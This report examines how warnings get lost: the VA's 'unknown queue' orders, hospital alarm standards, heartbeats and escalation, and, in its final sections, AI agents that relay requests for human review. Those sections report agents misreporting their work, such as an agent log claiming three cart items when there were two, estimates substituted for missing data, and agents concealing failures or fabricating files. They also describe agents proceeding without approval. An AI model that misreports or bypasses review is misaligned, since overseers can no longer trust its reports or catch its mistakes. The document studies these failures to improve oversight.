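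The Houston imaging studies also left out abnormalities that a radiologist forgot to code, because these never generated an alert. Measuring the care patients received avoids this gap. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* (2009) cites evidence that more than 40% of veterans with a positive stool test might not be getting a timely colonoscopy. That is far higher than the 7.7% in the imaging study, but whether patients have a colonoscopy also depends on appointments and on the patients themselves.

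Hospitals outside the VA miss results too. In an Australian emergency department, *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* found that 1,167 of 1,654 radiology reports (70.6%) had documented acknowledgement in the month before the hospital introduced an electronic system for it. This rate isn't directly comparable with Houston's figure for opened alerts, because the Australian reports included normal results.

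More recently, VA researchers have searched millions of records for abnormal results without a timely response. *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results* (2024) covers six kinds of test between 2006 and 2019. The searches are nationwide and do not depend on whether anyone opened an alert. The researchers call the cases they find "potentially missed" because software may not detect a good reason for not following up. The data end before the VA began replacing its records system in October 2020.

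Some VA facilities still needed basic procedures for handling test results in 2026. In August, the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) closed a recommendation that a facility specify how to assign substitutes for clinicians who order tests, according to VA OIG's *All Reports*. In September, the office closed another recommendation, which called for a formal process to track how well staff communicate results.

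### Orders that went to the "unknown queue"

In the Houston study, an order for another test counted as follow-up, which was reasonable as long as the order reached the department that had to carry it out. In the VA's new records system, made by Cerner (which Oracle bought in 2022), thousands of orders did not reach the intended department.

VA OIG's *New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022) explains the fault. A clinician placing an order had to choose a location from a menu. The software could deliver the order only if somebody had linked that location to that type of order, but the menu also offered locations without a link. If the clinician picked one of those, the software showed the order as successful but put it in a holding list called the unknown queue, so the department that should have scheduled the appointment did not receive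 it. As with the Philips heart recordings, the system had the information but did not pass it to anyone who could act on it.

The system went live at the Mann-Grandstaff medical centre in Spokane, Washington, on 24 October 2020. Four days later, after patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled, a radiology technician reported lost orders. Cerner's staff found more than 2,000 lost orders the next day. By June 2021 the total had passed 11,000, 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services.

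Hospital staff could not generate their own list of these orders until March 2022. Before that, a Cerner employee sent them a daily report, and staff cancelled and re-entered each order by hand. Cerner removed the unlinked locations from the menu in September 2021 and added a warning for clinicians in February 2022, 16 months after the system went live.

VA clinicians assessed 1,286 cases and identified 149 in which patients were harmed: two major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. "Minor" could mean no injury and no need for extra care, so the other 54 cases are better evidence of serious consequences. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a four-week follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, but nobody scheduled it. Six weeks after the first appointment, the patient called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself and went into hospital.

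### The department's reply

Donald Remy, then the VA's deputy secretary, accepted both of the OIG's recommendations but disputed much of the report. He called the queue a failsafe for orders the system could not deliver, and said human error was the main reason an order might go unfulfilled. He also argued that the radiology orders should not count, because staff had created them by mistake for walk-in patients.

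Remy was right that holding an undeliverable order is better than losing it, and managers at hospitals in the Pacific Northwest wanted to keep the queue once they knew how to use it. But the queue was of little use to people who didn't know it existed, and the OIG found no evidence that Cerner had given the VA usable information about it before the system went live. The VA's old system was safer because it warned clinicians about an invalid order and would not let them sign it. Remy's argument about radiology is also hard to reconcile with the patients who had asked about their missing scans, and it doesn't cover the 2,512 other orders.

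The two sides also disagreed about whether the problem was over. On 23 June 2022, the director of the records programme told the OIG that the queue held an average of 28 orders, but inspectors had found 522 that morning. Remy's letter may explain the difference. It gives 28 as the average for Spokane alone in May, whereas the inspectors had counted orders from six medical centres. Spokane had the most practice, so its low count was weak evidence that the other centres were coping.

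In September 2022, VA OIG closed its recommendation to review why Cerner had not told the VA about the queue, marking it "not implemented". In February 2023, it closed its other recommendation, to evaluate the queue and the fixes, as implemented.

### The new system in 2025 and 2026

According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the VA paused most further installations in April 2023 after veterans and clinicians said the system was not meeting expectations. *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion* (Donovan Smith and Butler, 2025) reported that by August 2025 the VA had linked the system to 4,601 cases of harm. That count covers every kind of fault, not just the unknown queue. One patient died after missing an appointment in 2022. The system had not added his name to the list that would have prompted staff to check on him.

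A VA spokesman told the reporters that more than 99% of the cases had involved no actual harm, and that managers had told staff to flag every potential issue. Over-reporting could well have inflated the total. But the VA had classified ten cases as catastrophic and 46 as major, together 1.2% of the total. The spokesman's figure allows for at most 46 harmful cases, so it can be right only if the VA had misclassified at least ten of those 56.

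In January 2026, Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* reported that the VA had not fully implemented 32 of the OIG's recommendations on its electronic health record system. The VA nevertheless installed the system at 13 more sites that year and planned another 26 for 2027, according to GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (2026). VA officials told the GAO that four medical centres in Michigan were generally meeting their performance targets, but a survey of users was not yet complete. Graham's *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause* (2026) reported that an association of VA physicians and dentists wanted the department to stop further installations until it had fixed problems at existing sites and independent reviewers had examined patient safety.

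The most recent public count of orders in the unknown queue appears to be the 522 that inspectors found in June 2022.

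## Standards and designs that reveal a lost warning

The VA's lost orders stayed hidden because the software showed each one as successful. A better design quickly exposes a failed delivery, either to the sender or to the person waiting for warnings. IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for medical alarms, has rules for this. According to HL7, which develops standards for exchanging health data, regulators around the world require medical devices to conform to IEC 60601-1-8.

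### Three classes of alarm system

In the second amendment to its standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2020) defines three classes of system that carry alarms from one machine to another.

A distributed information system passes on details of an alarm but does not guarantee delivery. It suits a nurse who has already heard the bedside horn and wants to see the heart rate on her phone. People rely on a distributed alarm system to learn of the alarm itself, so each part must confirm or guarantee delivery to the next. If delivery fails, the system must raise a technical alarm, which signals an equipment fault rather than a problem with the patient. A distributed alarm system with operator confirmation also lets the recipient accept or reject responsibility and sends the answer back to the middleware.

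| Class | When communication fails | Can a hospital rely on it for alarms? |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed information system | Remote devices that cannot raise a technical alarm must carry a warning not to rely on them | No |
| Distributed alarm system | Technical alarm on every relevant device | Yes, but it does not show whether anyone has responded |
| Distributed alarm system with operator confirmation | Technical alarm on every relevant device, plus a separate state for unanswered alarms | Yes |

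IEC gives one-way paging as an example of a system that needs the warning label. Older documents can mislead buyers because "distributed alarm system" once covered systems that did not confirm delivery, as IEC's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2014) shows.

A system with operator confirmation marks an alarm "responsibility undefined" if nobody accepts or rejects it within a set time. The IEC standard keeps this state separate from a broken link, which helps staff know whether to call another nurse or to repair the link and have someone walk the ward in the meantime. In the standard, "acknowledged" means only that someone has silenced the sound.

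Confirming delivery would not have been enough in Sacramento, where phones received alerts but held them silently until a nurse returned to the home screen. The problem might have been exposed by a different clause, which requires manufacturers to disclose either the longest delay before the receiving device signals the alarm or the time the system needs to raise a technical alarm. Testers check these delays under the heaviest load of normal use. Nobody could have given a maximum delay for the Sacramento phones, because it depended on when the nurse returned to the home screen.

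A technical alarm can also fail to reach anyone. A phone that has lost its connection must raise the alarm itself, which it cannot do with a flat battery. Even if every product a hospital buys conforms to the standard, the hospital can connect them in a way that nobody has tested. In its 2014 guidance, IEC therefore asks hospitals to manage the risks of the whole network and manufacturers to manage those of their own devices. The 2020 rules will also take time to reach the wards, because IEC advised countries to wait at least three years before making them mandatory, and hospitals keep equipment for longer than that.

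### One alarm through the IHE profile

The standard sets requirements for alarm systems but does not specify the messages between products from different vendors. IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise), an organisation that writes specifications for connecting hospital systems, specifies those messages in a set of rules called the Alert Communication Management profile. One of the profile's aims is to eliminate notification "black holes", according to IHE's *PCD Profile Alarm Communication Management Overview*.

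Suppose a patient's oxygen level falls. The bedside monitor reports the alarm to the alert manager, the middleware. The manager selects the nurse's phone and passes the message to the alert communicator, the system that runs the phones. Status messages return from the communicator to the manager, and from the manager to the monitor. IHE (2024) describes what these messages can report.

The manager normally sends the monitor a receipt at once. If the manager is down, no receipt arrives, so the monitor can display a warning at the bedside. The receipt confirms only that the alert reached the manager. IHE did not want the monitor to hold the connection open until a nurse answered, because that could take any length of time.

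If the manager works but the communicator is down, the manager does not get the "received by communications" status, which is the only one every communicator has to report.

The communicator can report a message as "undeliverable" if, for example, the nurse's phone is out of range. It can also add a reason, such as the phone being offline or set to "do not disturb". IHE makes this report optional because some devices, such as one-way pagers, cannot support it.

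The phone may also receive the message without the nurse noticing. The manager then gets "delivered" but not "read" or "accepted", if the phone supports those statuses. The communicator does not have to report that the nurse has failed to respond, so the manager has to work that out and decide whether to escalate. The IHE profile does not set the rules for escalation.

The system may also lose the nurse's answer after she accepts the alarm. If it treats a missing answer as a failure, the monitor keeps sounding or the manager alerts a second nurse. That is a nuisance, but it is much safer than losing the alarm.

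The profile makes it hard to do this consistently. The communicator may have its own lists of recipients, and some phones support statuses that others don't, so the manager cannot determine how many responses to expect. A missing "delivered" status could mean that the alarm was lost or that the device, such as a pager, doesn't support that status. A hospital can remove the ambiguity by recording which statuses each device supports. Without that record, a product could follow the profile and still provide no information about the last two hops, because the only compulsory status is close to what messaging companies call "sent".

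IHE also suggests pausing the monitor's own sound once returned statuses show that the alarm was delivered and the nurse accepted it. If delivery alone were enough, the bedside alarm would go quiet even when the nurse's phone made no sound. IEC's 2014 guidance recommends escalating an alarm even after a nurse accepts it if the condition remains uncorrected for an extended period.

The profile remains in IHE's November 2026 edition. IHE is also developing a newer family of profiles for connecting medical devices, but its *DEV Technical Framework* still lists the messages for delegating an alert and updating its acknowledgement as "reserved".

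### Heartbeats and the time they take

Status messages are sent only when there is an alarm, so a link that breaks between alarms can stay broken until the next one. Software engineers deal with this by keeping one alert permanently on. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* explains how to set this up in Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system. A rule whose condition is always true produces the alert. Alertmanager, the program that routes Prometheus's notifications, sends it every few minutes to an outside service. If the alert is more than a little late, the service warns the engineers, which it can do even when the company's whole network is offline.

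The detection delay depends on the interval between signals (T) and the number of misses before a warning (n):

(n − 1) × T ≤ delay ≤ n × T

With one signal a minute and a warning after three misses, the delay is between two and three minutes. If the chain breaks just after a signal arrives, the third miss comes three minutes later. If it breaks just before a signal is due, the first miss comes almost immediately and the third two minutes after that. The average is two and a half minutes, plus any slack and the time the warning itself takes to arrive.

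Warning after a single miss would be faster but noisier. Suppose the network loses 1% of signals at random while everything else works:

| Misses in a row before a warning | Average delay | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | About 14 a day |
| 2 | 1.5 minutes | About one a week |
| 3 | 2.5 minutes | About one every two years |

Real networks often lose several signals in a row, so false warnings would probably be more common than this. Still, two extra minutes is a small drawback compared with a warning that engineers would soon learn to ignore.

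At FirstEnergy, a test alarm sent every minute could have exposed the frozen alarm program within about three minutes, provided it had to pass through the part of the program that processed alarms. A simpler signal that the program was running could have continued during the freeze.

Prometheus's watchdog misses similar faults. Its rule uses no measurements, so it stays on even if an online shop's payment data has stopped arriving or someone has set the wrong limit for another alert. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* lists bad credentials, a bad address and firewalls among the faults that can stop the watchdog alert. But the watchdog has its own destination, and ordinary alerts may use a different address and different credentials, which can fail while the watchdog still arrives on time.

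The signal also ends at the outside service, so it cannot reveal a muted phone or an out-of-date on-call list. Many companies have the outside service report through PagerDuty, which also carries their ordinary alerts. A failure at PagerDuty could then block both the alerts and the warning that they have stopped. The outside service could avoid this by sending a text message directly.

A heartbeat is useless if nobody monitors it. Yellowbrick's *Always Firing Alerts*, part of the documentation for a database product, describes a watchdog alert that is sent to a "null receiver" to avoid unnecessary noise. The alert fires constantly, but no notification leaves the system. Unless the customer routes it elsewhere or monitors it another way, it can stop without anyone finding out.

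Heartbeats can also reveal jobs that never started. GitLab's *Periodic Job Monitoring* explains that the company's usual alerts cover scheduled jobs that run for too long, but only work if the job has started. GitLab therefore uses an outside service to which each job must send a signal at a set interval. If a backup job sends its signal only after making a usable backup, a missing signal will also reveal a job that started and then failed, as GitLab's did in 2017.

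### Heartbeats for hospital alarms

The July 2026 draft of IHE's *Point-of-Care Monitored Communication (PCMC)* adds heartbeats between the source of an alarm, such as a patient monitor, and the alert manager. The monitor sends regular signals even when no patient has an alarm, and the manager has to acknowledge each one in time. If the acknowledgments stop, the monitor can display a message to the caregiver at the bedside. If the signals stop, the manager can send a notification to the responsible caregiver's phone. A monitor can also signal that it is disconnecting, so that switching it off does not look like a fault.

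The draft recommends an interval of at most ten seconds for alarms, because some alarm standards require a system to announce an alarm within that time. But with a ten-second interval, detecting a failure could take almost 20 seconds. If the manager fails just after answering one signal, the monitor sends the next one ten seconds later and then allows another ten for the answer. A five-second interval would reduce this to ten seconds.

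More frequent signals mean more network traffic. Five hundred monitors that each send a signal every ten seconds produce 4.32 million signals a day, plus the answers. A gateway, a computer that connects many monitors to the manager, can instead send only its own 8,640 signals a day, but it then has to check its connection to each monitor and report any that drop out. This is a reasonable way to reduce traffic, but the manager's heartbeat no longer tests the link to the bedside, so a fault in the gateway's checking could hide a disconnected monitor.

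The heartbeat also goes only as far as the manager, so it does not test whether a nurse's phone will sound. IHE's *Devices (DEV) Domain* lists the heartbeat rules as published for trial use on 1 October 2026, so there has been little time to measure their effect in hospitals. The case for heartbeats in general also rests mostly on engineering argument. That argument is strong because the detection delay follows from the timing, but it does not show how many warnings heartbeats save in practice.

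### Escalation timers

An escalation timer catches both a lost message and a person who does not respond, because neither produces an acknowledgement. It needs a device that can send an acknowledgement. With a one-way pager, the system cannot distinguish a page that a nurse has ignored from one that the nurse has read and is acting on.

Each step adds delay. In one scenario in *Approaches to Clinical Alarm Management*, a patient rolls over and a monitoring lead comes off. The system waits 30 seconds before alerting a care assistant. She does not deal with it, so a minute later the system alerts the nurse. The total delay of 90 seconds is acceptable for a loose lead but much too slow for a cardiac arrest.

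Escalation also adds to someone else's alarm load. Suppose eight nurses each receive ten alarms an hour and leave one in five unanswered. A charge nurse who receives every escalated alarm will get 16 an hour, more than any of the nurses she is backing up, so she is likely to miss some too. A longer timer would reduce the number of escalated alarms by giving nurses more time to answer, but a lost alarm would take longer to reach anyone.

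Experts recommend escalation, but without figures to show that it shortens responses or prevents harm. In Sacramento, nobody noticed the escalated alarm either. The phones there were unusually bad, so this one case does not prove that escalation fails in general, but it does show that an escalation timer helps only if the alarm reaches the second recipient.

### Independent second channels

A second channel can carry a warning when a server, network or phone on the first fails. IEC suggests a redundant communication path as one way for medical equipment to return to a safe state. The two paths should differ in the parts most likely to fail, such as a hospital phone on Wi-Fi and a wired horn in the corridor.

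Sending every warning through both channels adds no delay, but people receive everything twice. A second channel used only after the first fails sends few messages, but its warnings are late by the time spent waiting for that failure. Sending a second copy to a different person also creates doubt about who should act, as in the Houston study of test results.

A second channel can hide the failure of the first. If the phone stops receiving alarms but the corridor horn still works, nurses keep responding and may not notice that they have lost their backup. Suppose each channel fails about once a year and stays broken until a test finds the fault. With monthly tests, each is down about 4% of the time, and both are down together about 0.2% of the time, or roughly 17 hours a year. With daily tests, the overlap falls to about a minute a year. These figures assume that the channels fail independently,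 but FirstEnergy's two servers did not fail independently.

The best measurement for hospitals is Shah and Senapati's comparison of two-way badges with one-way pagers. It is good evidence for a channel that lets people reply to confirm they received a warning, but it cannot show how much a second, independent channel would add.

### Tests that travel the whole path

An end-to-end test can expose faults that a heartbeat misses, including a wrong contact list and a phone that makes no sound, but it interrupts the person who has to confirm it. Frequent tests could add to alarm fatigue, and staff who expect a test at eight every morning may assume that a real alarm at that hour is another test.

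Software can take over the frequent tests if they end at the last step before the person, such as an inbox. Stapelberg (2015), a software engineer, had Prometheus email him a test alert every day. Each morning, shortly before he got up, a separate script checked his inbox and warned him only if the test had been missing for two days. Because the test went through the real mail system, this kind of test could have caught rejected emails like GitLab's if it had used the same sender and mail settings as they did.

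With this design, a break could last up to about three days before the script reported it. The warning also came by email, so a failed mailbox could have blocked it. Stapelberg's instructions sensibly have the user run the script before setting up the daily test, so that the "missing" warning should arrive straight away. Its arrival confirms that the warning works before anyone depends on it.

A single successful test is weak evidence against an intermittent fault. If a phone fails to sound for a share p of alerts, the chance that n tests expose the fault at least once is:

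1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A phone that misses 5% of alerts will pass a single test 95% of the time. It takes 59 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which is almost 20 days at three tests a day. This calculation assumes that tests fail as often as real alerts, which was not true in Sacramento, where staff tested phones they had just cleared.

Hospitals can get much more information from real alarms. A ward with 100 alarms a day could collect those 59 observations in about 14 hours by checking whether each recipient noticed the alert. Sacramento's tracking nurse did something similar and found silent alerts on the first day, which shows that such a check can find a fault but not how often hospitals would find one. Calling people about every alarm would also take too much time to continue indefinitely.

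### Local alarms that sound when the link fails

Hospitals that move alarms from the bedside to phones can keep the bedside horn as a backup. The standard covers one such case, requiring a device to turn its alarm sounds back on if staff have silenced all of them and the device then loses its link to the distributed alarm system. Staff can silence the sounds again, and the device then need not sound again for the same continuing failure.

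Kasparick, Golatowski and Timmermann, in *A Safe and Interoperable Distributed Alarm Notification System for PoC Medical Devices*, describe a more complete design. A phone or central screen sends the bedside device a message that it is ready to signal alarms, and the bedside horn switches off. The remote device must repeat this message within a set period, or the bedside device takes over again. During an alarm, the remote device must also report that it is signalling, so the bedside device can respond if a phone is still connected but has not started its alarm.

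The design allows a short delay before the horn sounds, in case another phone takes over. If a confirmation lasts ten seconds and the delay is five, a link that fails just after a confirmation could leave a new alarm silent for up to 15 seconds. Shorter times would shorten that silence, but the horn would then sound whenever the Wi-Fi dropped briefly, bringing back some of the noise that the phones had removed from the ward.

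Kasparick and colleagues say that their system has no single point of failure. That is true of the phones and the network but not of the bedside device, which has to detect both the patient's problem and the lost link. The phone's report also depends on its software, which could report that an alarm is sounding when the speaker has failed or the nurse has left the phone in a drawer. A horn behind a closed door may not be heard in the corridor.

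The evidence is a demonstrator with two bedside devices, a computer application and a smartphone linked to a watch. It kept the bedside devices quiet in normal use and responded to simulated faults, such as a lost wireless connection or a crashed application. Six physicians gave positive feedback in an unstructured evaluation. The demonstration is good evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but it cannot show whether nurses would reach patients sooner or whether the extra noise would be tolerable on a busy ward.

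## Warnings from and through AI systems

A hospital monitor raises an alarm when a reading passes a preset limit. An AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps) often has to work out for itself that a situation needs human attention. Its request may then pass through other agents, which reword it, before it reaches a person.

### From a subagent to a reviewer

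Suppose a company uses AI agents to clean up its customer database. A coordinating agent divides the job among subagents. One of them is about to delete 4,000 duplicate records when it finds that some have different order histories. It reports this to the coordinating agent, which can change the instructions, carry on regardless or ask a person.

Ordinary software usually handles the rest of the route. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, describes a common pattern in which fixed rules first decide which actions need approval. As a baseline, agents may read data freely, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and deleting data or moving money needs stricter approval. AWS advises against leaving this decision to a language model alone, because an attacker could plant text in the agent's material that causes the model to classify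 a dangerous action as harmless.

When an action needs approval, the workflow pauses and issues a token, a code that identifies the paused step. It sends the token by message queue, email or web request to an approval app, where a reviewer accepts or rejects the action. The app returns the token with the answer, and the workflow continues or stops. If nobody answers in time, the workflow can notify a second reviewer or a manager, or fall back on a safe option, usually blocking the action.

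The timer starts when the workflow pauses, so it still runs if an email is lost, an app crashes or a reviewer is on holiday. It does not cover messages from the subagent to the coordinating agent. In the example, the rule about deletions would still produce a request, but if the coordinating agent left out the order histories, the reviewer would see only a plan to remove 4,000 duplicates. A concern unconnected to any listed action, such as a subagent's finding that last month's sales figures look wrong, might produce no request.

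AWS tells developers to store the evidence for a decision, including the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, before they notify the reviewer. Reviewers who work from email can get a temporary link to this evidence. The links expire quickly, so a reviewer who opens the email the next morning may be unable to see the evidence.

Reviewers can also approve a type of action once and let later actions of that type proceed automatically. These "persistent trust grants" spare people routine requests, but someone who approved a small deletion in March will get no message about a larger one in June if the grant covers both. AWS recommends limiting each grant to a particular command or resource, and warns against grants that cover every operation of a type.

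Heartbeats are of limited help in detecting whether a request has reached its reviewer. On AWS's AgentCore service, an agent with an approval pending reports its status as "HealthyBusy", which shows that it is running but would be the same if the reviewer's email had gone astray. A badly written agent can also stop answering health checks while it waits for the reviewer. The service then ends the session after 15 minutes, so an approval that arrives an hour later is too late.

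### Waiting for an answer or carrying on

If an agent waits for approval and its request is lost, the job is delayed, and somebody eventually asks why it is unfinished. If the agent carries on without waiting, the job finishes on schedule and nobody notices the loss, because a reviewer who receives no request assumes that the agent did not need to send one.

| What goes wrong | Agent that waits | Agent that carries on |
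|---|---|---|
| The subagent never reports the problem | The action may go ahead, or the request may omit the problem | Same |
| The request to the reviewer gets lost | Delay until the timer runs out | The action goes ahead without review |
| The reviewer's approval gets lost | Delay, although the reviewer agreed | No effect |
| The reviewer's refusal gets lost | Delay, then usually a block | The action goes ahead against the reviewer's decision |

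Suppose an agent sends 200 requests a month and 2% of them get lost. If it waits four hours for a reply and then blocks the action, the four lost requests cause 16 hours of delay and leave four actions undone. If it goes ahead after four hours, it takes four actions that nobody has reviewed. Sending unanswered requests to a second reviewer, by a route that also loses 2% but fails independently of the first, would reduce the number that reach nobody to about one a year.

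Blocking until someone gives permission can be unsafe. If an agent finds a thief using an employee's password and needs permission to disable the account, the thief can keep using it while the agent waits. The agent should probably disable the account first and report afterwards, because an administrator can easily restore it. It should wait before deleting records, because they may be impossible to recover. For each kind of action, developers need to decide in advance whether the agent should act or wait, according to which mistake would be easier to reverse.

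### What an agent's report can leave out

A server normally forwards a warning unchanged or loses it, but a language model that summarises a warning writes a new message, which can be wrong even when it arrives on time.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user misled by the log of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. The agent logs its steps and asks for approval before taking an irreversible action. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm each ran three tasks at the same time. One participant asked for a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The log showed that the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

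Another task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer. The missing price should have prompted a person to step in, but the agent had replaced it with a number. An analyst at Enbridge similarly changed a message when he reported unreliable software as a false alarm.

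Across the three tasks, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. This measures how well people and the agent performed together, not how often the agent misreported its work. Still, it shows that a log that looks accurate is weak evidence that a task went well.

A summary can also repeat a mistake in the log. For their later studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote summaries by hand from Magentic-UI's logs. When a log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, they repeated the error in the summary, because software writing it would have had only the log to work from.

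*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results, substituting other sources or fabricating files. It also cites failures in groups of agents where one agent did not pass on information that another needed, or the agent that needed it did not ask.

Omissions accumulate across successive summaries, even when there is no intent to deceive. If each summary keeps an important detail 90% of the time, the detail remains after three summaries about 73% of the time. Resending the report may not help, because a model that omitted the detail as unimportant will probably omit it again. A better safeguard is to attach the subagent's original report to every summary, so that a reviewer can compare them.

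Mitchell and colleagues propose auditing summaries against the raw logs. They also suggest giving agents an impossible task, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to check that they report the failure. This could be an end-to-end test of whether bad news gets through, provided that the tester checks what reaches the person, because a subagent could report the missing file correctly and the coordinating agent could still leave it out.

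### When medical agents called for a clinician

One agent can also reject another's concern. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) organised language models like hospital staff. Up to three agents in the first tier screen a medical case, up to two in the second tier review it as specialists, and one in the third tier handles the hardest cases. Each agent gives a risk level, a confidence score between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and a recommendation on whether to escalate.

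When the tiers can confer, a case moves up only under this rule:

escalate = (at least one agent, or the tier as a group, flags the case) and (the next tier accepts it)

The second condition filters out needless escalations, but it can undo the benefit of having several agents review a case. If three first-tier agents each independently miss 20% of dangerous cases, all three will miss only 0.8% of them. But if the next tier wrongly rejects 10% of the dangerous cases it receives, about 10.7% of all dangerous cases will fail to move up. Adding more agents to the first tier cannot bring this below 10%.

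The software also chooses all the agents at the start. If it has assigned none to the next tier, a flagged case cannot be passed on. The flag may still reach a final agent, which receives every agent's opinion before it writes the decision.

The system beat the alternatives on four of five safety benchmarks. On ethical decisions in medical triage, it scored 62.0% using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 57.1% for the next best methods. Removing the first-tier agents hurt performance most, and putting the strongest models in that tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. This makes sense because a case that the first tier fails to flag never reaches the tiers above. But the benchmarks measured the safety of the system's answers, not whether it called a clinician when it should have.

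The agents tended to request a clinician when their confidence was higher. The system had rated most cases with confidence above about 0.9 as high or critical risk. Kim and colleagues see this pattern as a strength, since the system did not request help only when its confidence was low. A simpler explanation is that the score measures an agent's confidence in its own risk rating, and high confidence that a case is dangerous is a good reason to request a clinician.

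The pattern is still a concern for cases the agents were unsure about. Their instructions were to escalate these as well as high-risk cases. If they mainly escalated the high-risk ones, a clinician might not hear about an unusual case that the agents had failed to understand. A confidence score can also be wrong, so a low threshold for calling a doctor would not catch every such case.

Kim and colleagues then showed 20 triage scenarios to five or six doctors (the paper gives both numbers). The doctors made their own decisions before rating the system's. Their average ratings of whether human oversight had been necessary were moderately reliable, with an agreement score of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect. Agreement was poor on whether the output was appropriate (0.26) and absent on whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks (−0.10).

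The 0.61 means that the doctors tended to agree with one another, not that they agreed with the system. The doctors also knew from the start of the question that the system had recommended human oversight, so their answers are little help in judging cases where it should have called a doctor but did not. Feedback from the doctors raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. If this refers to the 20 scenarios, the gain is four cases, which is promising but too few to rely on.

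### What reviewers catch

A request that reaches a person does little good if the person approves a mistake. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people whether an agent's answers to finished tasks were right. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each format had different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

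The researchers built the checklist into a new interface and tested it on 12 other people. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using Magentic-UI's existing display for four and the new interface for the other four. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful improvement. The averages in the paper allow a more detailed breakdown:

| | Existing display | New interface |
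|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with both the old display and the new interface, and they were more confident when they missed them with the new one. All of the new interface's gain came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the old display. Participants did catch mistakes about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, which would matter to someone reviewing answers all day.

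The participants knew their job was to look for mistakes and had nothing else to do. Several said they would put in less effort in everyday life. But the study was small, and judging a finished answer is different from approving a single action. If reviewers of approval requests did equally well, a chain that delivered 98% of requests would catch about 53% of mistakes, and perfect delivery would raise that only to 54%.

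### Whether agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing an AI agent's work makes people worse at reviewing it. An agent produces more text than its user can read, and frequent requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", in which the user stops paying close attention. Users who leave the work to the agent also get less practice at it, so they gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

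The first part of the argument has the best support, since developers of several agents have also identified approval fatigue as a weakness. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is more indirect and comes largely from older kinds of automation, users' own accounts, and early research on brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures how well someone spots an agent's mistakes after a year of reviewing its work. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, not something they have observed.

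They also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.

Some evidence suggests that users adapt. The Singapore Consensus, a statement on AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted their agents more often. These users may have learned when to step in. But they can interrupt only if they are watching or if something alerts them, so this kind of oversight depends more on warnings than approving each step does.

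Better explanations and logs would only partly solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that they help, but warn that explanations can also create unjustified trust. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants had higher confidence when they accepted wrong answers, which supports the warning, although that study tested only one new interface. Better software also cannot shorten a reviewer's shift or supply missing expertise.

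The last objection is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, will not need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that even a capable agent has to serve people with conflicting needs. In the aquarium task, for example, ticket prices varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. An agent would have had to ask to know which one to use.

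Of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose, planting known errors in an agent's output is the most useful for measuring oversight. A reviewer who catches 13 errors in 24 has only about a 5% chance of catching all five planted errors in a test, so even a short test would probably reveal the problem. The organisation would have to make sure that nobody acted on a planted error. The researchers also recommend breaks and rotating reviewers between tasks, which do not depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired.

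### The flagged account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

AI companies also run software that looks for signs of danger in what their users write. The company is a relay for these warnings, because someone there has to decide whether to tell anyone outside.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old who had used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). In September the province sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The province alleges that OpenAI's safety systems flagged the shooter's account months before the attack and that the company did not alert the police (The Yeshiva World, *OPENAI SUED*). The lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of failing to deliver promised safety reforms, despite Altman's public apologies (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew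 of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

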